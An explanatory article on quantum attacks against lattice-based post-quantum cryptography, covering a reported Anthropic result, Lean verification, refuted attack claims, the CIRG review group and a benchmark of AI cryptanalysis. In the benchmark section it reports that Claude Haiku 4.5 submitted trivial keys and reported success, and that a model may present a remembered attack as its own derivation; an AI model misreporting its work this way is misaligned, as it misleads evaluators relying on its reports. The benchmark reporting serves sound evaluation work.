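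Module-LWE lies between plain LWE and Ring-LWE. Its matrix A is a k-by-k grid of polynomials with n coefficients each, and k is called the rank. With k = 1 it is Ring-LWE, and with n = 1 it is plain LWE. Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé introduced it in a 2015 paper, according to Cryptology City, an online guide to the literature. In 512 dimensions, plain LWE needs 262,144 numbers to describe A. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has n = 256 and k = 2, so it needs only 1,024. The pattern that makes A this compact may also help an attacker.

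### The main theorem

The most precise short statement of the result comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For module lattices of rank k over a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n, a quantum computer can solve certain problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in time

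n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. The formula leaves out factors that grow only polynomially with the length of the input. If k stays fixed while n grows, the time becomes n^O(log n), where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n.

Computer scientists call this growth quasi-polynomial. It is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. Leaving the constant aside, n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²), with logarithms to base 2. As n goes from 256 to 512 to 1,024, the exponent (log n)² goes from 64 to 81 to 100. An exponential attack that took 2^64 steps at n = 256 would take 2^128 at 512 and 2^256 at 1,024. Doubling n therefore adds far fewer bits of security against the new algorithm than the rough doubling designers had assumed.

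ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank k. With n fixed at 256, the formula becomes 2^(64 · poly(k)), ignoring constants, which is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a speedup as these standards move to larger versions. Falcon, by contrast, reaches its larger version by doubling n from 512 to 1,024. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) includes Falcon, under its official name FN-DSA, among the schemes whose security analysis the result could affect. He adds that even a degree of 1,024 is much smaller than the attack requires.

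The role of the rank was not clear to everyone at first. In a blog post written just before the papers came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers (*Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson, 2026). He attributed the attack's impracticality to huge constants. In a later update, reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he called the exponential dependence on rank the most important new information. He wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that dependence. His first conclusion holds for a fixed rank and a growing degree, but it is too broad for Module-LWE in general.

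A theorem about LWE with one range of moduli and errors may not apply to a scheme outside that range. Ryan points out that the modulus and the size of the error strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Smart notes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that LWE gets easier if the modulus q increases while the error stays the same size. An error of 2 hides much more when there are only 17 possible remainders than when there are a million. With RSA, by contrast, a larger modulus makes the attacker's job harder.

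The algorithm also requires a large, reliable quantum computer of the kind that could run Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for breaking RSA and elliptic curves, and needs far more computation than Shor's does. Anthropic found no faster attack on any mainstream lattice scheme for ordinary computers, but other researchers have found attacks that are faster, at least asymptotically. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

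### How the ring structure can help an attacker

Cryptographers already had a quantum attack for the simplest structured lattices. An ideal lattice has rank one, and in the easiest case it consists of all the multiples of a single polynomial g. In 2009 Craig Gentry used ideal lattices to build a system for computing on encrypted data. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that this famous system, with the standard choice of ring, is vulnerable to a polynomial-time quantum attack. When the secret key is a short g and the public key is an unhelpful description of the same lattice, such an attack works roughly like this:

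1. **Find any generator.** A quantum computer finds a polynomial h whose multiples make up the lattice. This step uses the same ability to detect hidden periods that Shor's algorithm relies on. The coefficients of h are usually enormous, so h is useless as a key.
2. **Turn multiplication into addition.** The polynomials h and g differ only by a factor u, called a unit, whose reciprocal also belongs to the ring. Taking logarithms turns h = u·g into a sum. The logarithms of the units form a lattice of their own, and because g is short, the logarithm of h lies close to one of its points.
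3. **Round to the nearest unit.** Finding the nearest lattice point is normally hard. For these rings, though, mathematicians can write down short, nearly perpendicular vectors for the lattice of units, so simple rounding is enough. Dividing h by the resulting u gives g, or an equivalent key.

The ring supplies the shortcut in the third step. A random lattice has no units and no ready-made set of good vectors.

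At higher ranks, the lattice no longer consists of the multiples of one polynomial, so there is no single generator to find. The attack does not apply even to Ring-LWE, because the attacker has to find two short polynomials together, the secret and the error, which leads to a rank-two lattice. A June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog described the retreat to claims about rank two and above as yet another narrowing of what people believed to be safe.

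Anthropic's algorithm extends the threat from rank one to any fixed rank. Like the older rank-one attack, it depends on the ring's algebraic structure for its speedup. It is slower, taking quasi-polynomial rather than polynomial time, and its running time rises steeply with the rank.

The other three papers concern lattices more generally, and they make unstructured lattices look safer. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the papers show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and that they refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. A result of the first kind, called a reduction, can support a scheme's security by showing that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. CIRG considers these findings and Anthropic's failure to find a better quantum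 attack on unstructured lattices to be meaningful evidence for the security of schemes that use them. The failure is weaker evidence than the reductions, because its value depends on how thoroughly the models searched.

### From a valid proof to a valid attack

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Developers found a serious bug in it in 2026. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. If independent kernels accept a proof, an error in its logic is very unlikely. The remaining risk is that the statement it proves differs from the one intended.

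Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean is that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in the natural numbers when n > 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and the statement is false.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would alert people to the problem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalises LWE but accidentally defines the error so that it is always zero. Ordinary algebra then recovers the secret, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that the problem is easy. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny Lean files to test for such tricks, most of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three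 of the seven use misleading definitions and pass every automated check, including one by a second kernel, so only a person who reads the definitions can catch them.

Reading the definitions can take a lot of work. Xena mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. A formal theorem about Module-LWE needs definitions of the ring, the lattice, the error distribution and the quantum computer. Someone who knows both Lean and lattices needs to compare each definition with the one cryptographers use.

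A theorem about an attack must include its running time. Proving only that some algorithm solves Module-LWE would be worthless, because exhaustive search solves it too. The discovery is that an algorithm can solve it in quasi-polynomial time. A formal proof of that must specify which operations the machine can perform and count how many the algorithm uses.

Proving how fast an algorithm runs used to be a weak point of Lean. In April 2024 a cryptographer announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE, and within about a week readers found an error that he could not repair. Later that month, members of the Lean community (2024) discussed whether they could formalise the paper, if only to locate its errors. One of them thought that the hardest part might be proving that the non-quantum steps run in polynomial time. Another said that Lean was not equipped for reasoning about algorithms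 at all. Since then, the Lean project *ForShor* has proved that Shor's algorithm gives the right answer and that its circuit needs only O(n^(2+ε)) gates, where ε can be any small positive number.

A formal argument about cost can also refute a claimed attack. Earlier in 2026 another paper announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a puzzle about extracting a hidden number from many quantum states. Wen and Zheng have linked a structured relative of this puzzle to Module-LWE, so a fast solution could have affected the standards. Critics proved that the algorithm either gives wrong answers or needs, on average, a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/9). They released Lean code for their argument. They could have missed the problem if they had checked correctness and speed separately, because the algorithm could have been correct or fast, but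 not both.

A paper usually contains more claims than its Lean files do. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the Lean files for Anthropic's lattice papers cover the main claims. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo warns that formal correctness does not make the Lean theorems equivalent to every published claim, and in support he links to a document titled "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Anyone relying on a particular claim, such as the running time at a given rank, should find the corresponding Lean theorem.

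Even a perfect formalisation of the main theorem wouldn't establish how many operations an attack on ML-KEM-512 would take. The theorem describes how the number of operations grows, and O(log n) can hide a constant of any size.

### A slower-growing cost can still be higher

An asymptotic result describes how an attack's cost grows as sizes increase without limit, while a concrete estimate gives the cost at one size. One attack can therefore be faster than another asymptotically but slower at a particular size. In an invented example, an older attack takes 2^(n/4) operations, a newer one takes 2^(20 · (log n)²), and the schemes in use have n between 256 and 1,024.

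| n | Older attack | Newer attack | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^1,280 | Older |
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^1,620 | Older |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^2,000 | Older |
| 8,192 | 2^2,048 | 2^3,380 | Older |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,920 | Newer |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^5,120 | Newer |

The newer attack requires more computation than the older one at every size in use, although the amount grows much more slowly with n. It requires less only when n exceeds about 15,500, and at that size neither attack is remotely feasible.

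Aaronson warned that researchers often improve constants, and this example shows that the constants to worry about are those in the exponent. If engineers made every operation a million times faster, that would be like cutting the newer attack from 2^1,280 operations to about 2^1,260 at n = 256, and the older attack would still be faster. But if someone reduced the 20 in the exponent to 2, the newer attack would take 2^128, 2^162 and 2^200 operations at the three sizes in use, and it would be faster than the older attack at n = 1,024. Reducing the 20 to 1 would make the two attacks equal at n = 256 and the newer one faster at both larger sizes.

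CIRG estimated how many quantum operations the 2026 algorithm would need to break ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Even 2^1000 would be far too few, under assumptions that favour the attacker. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack before making the estimate, so the figure doesn't just reflect a careless first version. However, the estimate is rough and is not part of the Lean proof.

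The number 2^1000 has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe, about 10^80 of them, had been a quantum computer performing a billion operations per second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 2^354 operations. The summary of Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) mentions running times longer than the life of the galaxy, which greatly understates how long 2^1000 operations would take.

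Older attacks need far fewer operations than the new algorithm, although still too many to be practical. To choose sizes for an LWE scheme, designers usually run a program called the lattice estimator, which calculates how many operations each known lattice attack would need. Smart explains that they generally accept a set of sizes if the result is above 2^128. PQShield (2026), a company that specialises in post-quantum cryptography, reviewed such estimates and found that every version of ML-KEM meets or exceeds its target security level. The new algorithm wouldn't lower these estimates, even if a quantum operation were no harder to perform than an ordinary one, because other attacks need far fewer operations.

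Some reports gave CIRG's figure in the wrong unit. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) stated that the attack would require a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. CIRG's figure counts operations, which measure the work the machine has to do, while the number of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, measures its size. A small computer can perform a huge number of operations if it runs for long enough, so the number of qubits can't be worked out from CIRG's figure, and CIRG's statement doesn't give one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) used the correct unit. Both versions lead to the correct conclusion that the attack is impractical, but the mistake could mislead anyone who later compares the figure with the size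 of real quantum computers.

By 5 December nobody appeared to have published an error in the main theorem or a substantially more efficient version of the algorithm. Five days is too short to conclude much from that, and Ryan expects the full assessment to take weeks or months. Anthropic reported that it had tried to extend the method into a practical threat and failed. CIRG still thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and regards their effect on the resources needed to break the actual standards as a key question.

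The formula gives a rough idea of how large an improvement would have to be. If researchers reduced poly(k) to k itself and removed every hidden constant and extra factor, attacking ML-KEM's three versions, with k equal to 2, 3 and 4, would take 2^128, 2^192 and 2^256 quantum operations. These exponents match the key lengths of AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, the ciphers against which NIST measures the three versions. Even that improvement would only bring the algorithm to about the level of security that the standards already aim for.

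## What outside cryptographers and peer review add

Besides whether an attack works, cryptographers want to know how it compares with earlier attacks, whether someone has already published it, what it assumes, and whether anyone uses the scheme it targets. Answering these questions takes knowledge of the field, which running the attack or checking its proof in Lean doesn't provide.

### What a specialist looks for

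An attack is an advance only if it beats the best earlier attack by some measure, so someone has to know what the best earlier attack is. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices came with a machine-checked proof, but cryptographers had to work out that older attacks on ML-KEM need far fewer operations. Someone also has to know the literature well enough to recognise an old idea. When HAWK's designers confirmed Anthropic's attack, they also corrected the credit for some of its parts.

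Hidden assumptions are harder to find because they can look like routine steps. The dual attacks on learning with errors relied on the assumption that thousands of scores were independent, and about two years passed before anyone showed that it led to contradictions.

An attack can also be correct but irrelevant. It may solve a problem that only resembles the one a real scheme relies on, or solve the right problem only for sizes and error ranges that nobody uses.

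### Four routes to scrutiny

Specialists see a new result at different stages and under different conditions:

| Route | Usual speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint archive | Days | Nobody has to check the argument before it appears |
| Public mailing list or chat server | Hours to weeks | Volunteers choose what to read, so a less exciting claim may get no attention |
| Invited experts before release | Weeks | The finder picks the reviewers and decides when they may speak |
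| Conference or journal | Months, sometimes over a year | A few busy reviewers, who rarely rerun code or check every line |

A conference accepts a paper when a few specialists find it sound and worth publishing, but the paper can still be wrong. The impossible differential trails described earlier came from published articles. Reviewers can also miss weaknesses during long public scrutiny. Anthropic points out that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude found its weakness.

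Invited review is most convincing when the reviewers would rather find a mistake, as HAWK's designers would have. A list of names in the acknowledgements is much weaker evidence, because those experts may have talked to the author without reading the proof.

### Chen's algorithm, April 2024

Lattices are full of repeating patterns, as Schneier (2024) notes in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, and quantum computers are good at finding hidden periods. An efficient quantum attack on lattices is therefore plausible enough that experts can't dismiss a claim of one without reading it. Three such claims have drawn wide attention since 2024.

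Yilei Chen posted the first, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors for certain ranges of moduli and errors, in April 2024. Matthew Green wrote that a correct result would mean a very bad time for applied cryptography, in a post that Malware News republished as *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*. He added that he was not an expert in lattices or quantum algorithms; few people are experts in both.

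The people checking Chen's proof spent more than a week on it and traded ideas on Discord, according to SandboxAQ's *A Close Call*. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen could not fix it and withdrew the claim about learning with errors. There is no sign that AI had a part in the paper or in finding the error.

### Luo's determinant, May 2026

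On 17 May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University posted the last part of a four-part series on lattices. Luo claimed to break ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and two versions of NTRU, an older lattice scheme, at every standard size. The attack would need only about 1,400 error-corrected qubits.

Luo started from the older quantum attack on rank-one lattices, which finds a generator and then rounds to the nearest unit. ML-KEM's lattices have a higher rank, so Luo replaced each one with the multiples of a single quantity, the determinant of a matrix built from the public key. The attack would then look for a short generator of those multiples.

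Ivezic (2026), in *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, describes the flaw that he and the cryptographer Jasmine Sandler found in Luo's attack. The attack computes a determinant that is the same for any two ML-KEM keys with the same public matrix A, even if their secrets differ, so it can't recover the key. Similarly, the matrix with rows (17, 0) and (t, 1) has determinant 17 whatever t is, so nobody can learn anything about t from the determinant.

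Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, confirmed this flaw by 25 May, eight days after Luo's post. Thomas Espitau, another lattice specialist, found that the algorithm also returns a single element of the ring instead of the short vector of several elements that the problem calls for. Ivezic and Sandler listed further errors. The algorithm treats √2 as a unit, although its reciprocal is not in the ring. By the paper's own formulas, one set of registers needs nearly three million qubits, about two thousand times the advertised total.

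Two of the faults show why some checks need a specialist. Luo reported 100,000 simulated trials with a wide margin of success, but the trials simulated a statistical model of one intermediate quantity. They did not include the attack itself, even at sizes small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The section on HAWK relied on a theorem from a paper Espitau had co-written, and he recognised that the paper had proved something different. Lean could have accepted a proof that assumed the misquoted theorem.

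Ivezic doesn't mention any use of AI by Luo or the critics. Language models often misquote sources, but people do too, so the errors alone don't show that a model was involved.

### Simon's algorithm, July to October 2026

Daniel Simon had a far stronger record. In the 1990s he found a quantum algorithm that led Peter Shor to the one that breaks RSA. His draft, dated 31 July 2026, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Simon submitted it to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 3 August, and it went online without peer review on 6 August, according to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026).

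The problem is to find a hidden n-bit number d. Each sample is a quantum state that combines two values, a random one and the same one plus d, with arithmetic modulo N = 2^n. Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, set out the approach:

1. A standard transformation and a measurement turn each sample into one qubit and a known random label y. The hidden number survives in the qubit's phase, an angle equal to yd/N of a full turn.
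2. The algorithm takes many of these qubits together. Every pattern of zeros and ones picks out a subset of the labels, and the sum of that subset determines the pattern's phase.
3. The algorithm measures every bit of the sum except the top one. Two sums remain possible, N/2 apart. Their phases differ by half a turn if d is odd and not at all if d is even, so comparing them would reveal the last bit of d.
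4. The qubits still hold a record of which subset produced each sum, and this record prevents the comparison. The algorithm has to erase it.

Oded Regev proposed this approach in 2004, but his way of erasing the record needs an efficient solver for a hard subset-sum problem. Simon proposed splitting the qubits into groups and erasing the record with simple operations on each group.

Specialists gathered on a Discord server to check the proof. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) names Apon, Daniel J. Bernstein, Elena Kirshanova and Sam Jaques among them, and Simon joined in. By 9 August they had found problems in two of the four lemmas. Lemma 3 treated certain quantities as independent. These quantities are independent if all outcomes are equally likely, but not in the algorithm. Simon acknowledged the mistake on the page for *A Polynomial-Time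 Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) and rewrote the proof. In Lemma 4, he had replaced a sum of positive and negative terms with a quantity that can't be negative. If the true value were negative, the algorithm could return the wrong bit every time, so repeating it wouldn't help.

These were faults in the argument, and an algorithm can work even if its proof doesn't. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) then proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself can't work, because it effectively uses only the top third of each label's bits. The low bits matter as much as the high ones. For example, if d is about a third of N, changing the label y by 1 turns the phase by about a third of a circle, so someone who doesn't know the last few bits of y can't connect the phase to d. The paper was public by 15 August, nine days after Simon's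 draft. Seyoon Ragavan had privately helped Simon with one of the draft's corollaries before co-writing the refutation.

In September, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) showed in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms* that any algorithm of Regev's type fails if it discards much more than log n bits of each label after the measurement in step 3. Their paper also comes with Lean code. Bernstein (2026) read the August paper's bound of 2^(n/9) as a minimum ratio of computation to success probability. If so, the algorithm would be no advance for large n, because Greg Kuperberg's 2005 method takes about 2^O(√n) time.

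Guo and Yang submitted their own paper on 17 August. They gave rigorous versions of Simon's four lemmas but concluded that even these don't establish that the algorithm works, so repairing the proof line by line would not have been enough.

Simon added a note about the refutation to his paper on 7 October and posted a revision the next day. Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result. A revised algorithm could avoid their theorem only by keeping more of the labels or by leaving Regev's approach, so readers of any new version can check whether it does either.

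AI had a small part in the checking. Kirshanova reported that a separate AI-assisted analysis had flagged a possible bug in Lemma 4, where people had found one too. Nobody has reported that AI devised the algorithm or the theorem that refuted it.

Even a correct algorithm would have left a lot of work for specialists. Wen and Zheng's link between a relative of the puzzle and Module-LWE holds only for certain parameters and for one form of the problem. Nobody had worked out what Simon's algorithm would do to ML-KEM. By the parameters in *Beyond LWE* (2026), the algorithm needs at least on the order of n^13 samples for each bit of d. Some commentators put 768 into that formula to estimate the work needed to attack ML-KEM-768, but 768 is part of the name of a parameter set, not Simon's n. The draft also appeared to threaten plain LWE most directly. That would have made FrodoKEM one of the most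 exposed schemes, even though cautious users choose it because it avoids structured lattices.

Experts dealt with all three claims in eight or nine days. Most errors take longer to find, but these were caught quickly because a claimed break of the new standards immediately attracts the best people in the field. An exaggerated speedup on an obscure cipher might go unchecked for years.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

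The review of Anthropic's lattice results began in private. In mid-November, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in the Slack channel of about 20 cryptographers who were preparing for a two-day workshop on lattices at MIT. The informal message asked them to share the draft only with close collaborators, according to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*. The participants read it overnight and compared notes in the morning. CNN dates the message to 15 November and CIRG to the 16th, so the cryptographers had about two weeks before publication on the 30th.

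Workshop participants then formed CIRG. Its members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Green, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Chris Peikert, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* lists Daniele Micciancio among the founders. Several of them are leading authorities on lattices, so the group was unusually well qualified to judge this result.

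CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who first drew public attention to CIRG's website, wrote that the group was not an Anthropic group. But it depended on Anthropic for access to the draft and permission to discuss it. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell computer scientist, told CNN that the release date kept shifting and that he didn't think the news was the group's to share. Some members also have commercial ties. Peikert, for example, is chief scientific officer at the blockchain company Algorand. When CIRG launched, it had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

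CIRG's statement of 30 November, which the group called an initial assessment, is strongest on what the result means for the standards. The group doesn't say which parts of the proof its members checked. It gives a bound on the number of operations without the calculation behind it, so outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust. The group could also hardly have verified in two weeks how hard Anthropic's models had searched for attacks on other lattice schemes. It asks AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

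Private review can feed rumours when many people know that a secret exists. According to Aaronson, the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone else used AI models to guess likely titles until one matched. Meanwhile, rumours spread that a laboratory had broken RSA, which the paper doesn't affect. Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, publicly assured people that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why reassuring the public had been left to people like him. Anthropic could have stopped much of the alarm, without revealing the algorithm, by briefly stating what the paper did not affect.

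### Who will check everything else

Few results will get two weeks of attention from 21 specialists. In July, Green argued on Cryptography Engineering that checking results is now the bottleneck. Models had given him surprising answers to questions that had long interested him, but he finds that they are much better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones, so an apparent discovery often takes more human attention. Attacks like the one on HAWK are an exception, but most results still need a human reader, and Green expects this to slow progress.

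The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the field's main conferences and its preprint archive, has a forum discussion called "IACR in the Age of AI". An applied cryptographer mentioned it in a comment under Green's post and described what worries reviewers. Many useful papers combine two known protocols and prove the combination secure. Such papers have deserved a place at good conferences because the details are easy to get wrong, even though the idea is rarely surprising. If a model can write one in a few hours, complete with proof, code and benchmarks, conferences will receive far more of them than people can review, and each will count for less, even if a person wrote it.

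The commenter would like machine-checkable proofs to become the default, so that reviewers could trust the logic and spend their time judging whether the result is new and useful. Green agrees that such proofs help, but experts would still have to check that the formal statements match the claims. Strictly requiring proofs would also suit cryptanalysis badly, because the evidence for an attack like the one on seven-round AES is largely experiments and a count of operations. The commenter objects to replacing human reviewers entirely with language models, as some people would, and a model that can't reliably tell a real result from a merely plausible one would review papers poorly.

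Other cryptographers worry more that too little of this work will reach them. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because cryptographers trust a scheme only after it has survived such attempts. Peikert wants laboratories to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks along with successful ones. Designers would then know more about which schemes are strong, but reviewers would have more work. A failed attack is also harder to check than a successful one, because the referee has to decide whether the model tried the right ideas.

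## Measuring how good models are at cryptanalysis

A published attack shows that a model can sometimes do cryptanalysis, but not how often it succeeds or where it fails. To find that out, researchers need a fixed set of targets, the same limits for every model and a record of the failures. Cryptanalysis suits this kind of testing because a program can check a practical attack by running it. CryptanalysisBench, the test by Fluri and colleagues that supplied many of the earlier examples, shows how heavily the score still depends on which targets the researchers choose, how long each model has and what counts as success.

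### The targets

Each of the 191 tasks concerns one published scheme. NIST competitions supplied 183 of them: 15 block ciphers, 50 hash functions, 55 schemes for small devices and 63 post-quantum schemes. The other eight are six established ciphers, FEAL-4, a textbook example of a weak cipher, and AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Most of the NIST schemes are losing entries, which often have weaknesses. Nobody planted those weaknesses for the test, and some went unnoticed for years.

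Someone had already published a practical attack on 49 of the schemes, but Fluri and colleagues knew of no attack on the other 142 that was fast enough to run within the test's limits. Each model gets these schemes at full strength and in three scaled-down variants. The easy variants should take about 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break, the medium ones 2^40 to 2^60, and the hard ones 2^60 to 2^80. Researchers have agreed ways to weaken ciphers such as AES by removing rounds. For most other schemes, Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and proposed the weaker parameters.

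An attack program gets eight processor cores for two hours, which allows about 2^46 operations at a billion simple operations per second on each core. A model can therefore break a correctly scaled hard variant only by finding an attack that needs thousands of times fewer operations than the variant was designed to require.

### How the test checks an attack

The test runs in two containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine. The agent works in one, with the scheme's source code, ordinary programming tools and instructions for the security game. The other runs the challenger, which generates the keys and answers only the requests that the game permits, so the agent can't read the key from memory or disk. Some tasks offer several games, and the agent has to win only one, so a forged message counts as much as a recovered key.

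The agent has at most two hours to submit a program that carries out the attack by itself. The verifier runs this program in a clean environment against new secrets. It also checks that the program stayed in the same game session throughout, so the program can't keep restarting the game until it wins by chance.

One successful run is convincing when the attacker has to recover a key, forge a message or find a collision. For indistinguishability games, the verifier applies the rule of at least 17 wins in 20. With pure guessing, all 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. The number of sequences that pass is:

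- 1,140 with exactly 17 wins
- 190 with 18
- 20 with 19
- 1 with 20

That makes 1,351 sequences, so a guesser passes with probability 1,351/1,048,576, or about 0.13%. Five hundred guessed submissions would produce fewer than one false pass on average.

The strict rule also rejects some real attacks. Cryptographers would regard a cipher as broken if an attacker could tell two encrypted messages apart 60% of the time. Such an attack would pass the 17-of-20 rule only about 1.6% of the time, while one that was right 90% of the time would pass about 87% of the time. Running a thousand games would clearly distinguish a 60% success rate from guessing, but verification would take fifty times as long.

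### The scores

Fluri and colleagues ran five models through the whole test twice, and counted a task as solved if either run succeeded. A model that solves a particular task half the time therefore gets credit for it three times in four. The table shows how many tasks each model solved. The first column is out of 49, and each of the others covers between 135 and 142 tasks:

| Model | Schemes with known practical attacks | Easy variants | Medium variants | Hard variants | Full strength, no known practical attack |
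|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 50 | 33 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 27 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 24 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 31 | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 20 | 13 | 12 | 6 |

In the first column, about 78% of each model's successes exploit the scheme's design, and the rest exploit mistakes in the submitted code.

Counts of solved hard variants overstate the models' skill at cryptanalysis. Mythos 5 solved 24, but it broke only about eight of them by cryptanalysis, and the other four models broke about one each that way. GLM-5.2 solved 12 and Opus 4.8 solved 10, but the difference comes from faulty code and faulty scaling. The difference between models is more meaningful on the easy variants, where Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by cryptanalysis and Opus 4.8 broke 21.

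The full-strength scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of these schemes have a practical attack to find. If only a few do, Mythos 5's score of 12 could be close to the maximum.

The models usually found the right weakness but failed to turn it into a working program. Opus 4.8 failed three tasks because it attempted a harder goal when an easy forgery would have been enough. Several models gave the equations to a general-purpose solver, which ran out of time. Mythos 5 was better at writing specialised solvers, which explains most of its lead on schemes with known attacks.

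Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 schemes with known attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, and Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude models in the comparison each broke at least 30. Haiku 4.5 often ignored the source code, submitted something like an all-zero key, and reported success.

### What sixteen hours bought

To see how much the time limit mattered, Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. It then broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. Among the other 142 schemes, the number it broke in at least one version rose from 61 to 75.

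The model spent most of the extra time on programming and computation. Across all versions of those 142 schemes, 57 attempts that had failed in two hours succeeded with more time. In about 49 of them, the model had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. For the encryption scheme DME, it had also derived the formula that undoes the encryption but ran out of time to program it. The finished attack runs in seconds. After 8.9 hours, the model broke SIKE, a key-exchange scheme, with the attack that researchers had published when they broke it in 2022.

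Twelve tasks went from a win to a loss when the models had more time, although more time can't make a task harder. Fluri and colleagues attribute these reversals to chance. The 36 known breaks by Opus 4.8 and the 37 by Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are therefore too close to rank those models.

The long run also had some near misses, in which Mythos 5 found a valid collision or recovered a key but never delivered a working attack program. A person could have easily finished some of these attacks, so the score probably understates what the model could do with a human partner. With 47 of 49 schemes broken, this set of known attacks has almost no room left to measure stronger models.

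### Did the models remember the attacks?

Almost all the known attacks were public long before the models were trained, so the training data may have included them. The agents had internet access for installing software, but the rules forbade them to look up their targets, and the logs contain no such searches. A model could still recall an attack from its training data. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 immediately identified FEAL-4 as a famously broken cipher. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 didn't mention the known attack. They translated the cipher into equations and gave them to a solver.

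The prompt instructs models to work from first principles and not to recall attacks they might have seen in training, which makes it harder to tell whether a model derived an attack or remembered it. On the scheme TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed and then that it had to work without them. A model following this instruction may present a remembered attack as its own derivation.

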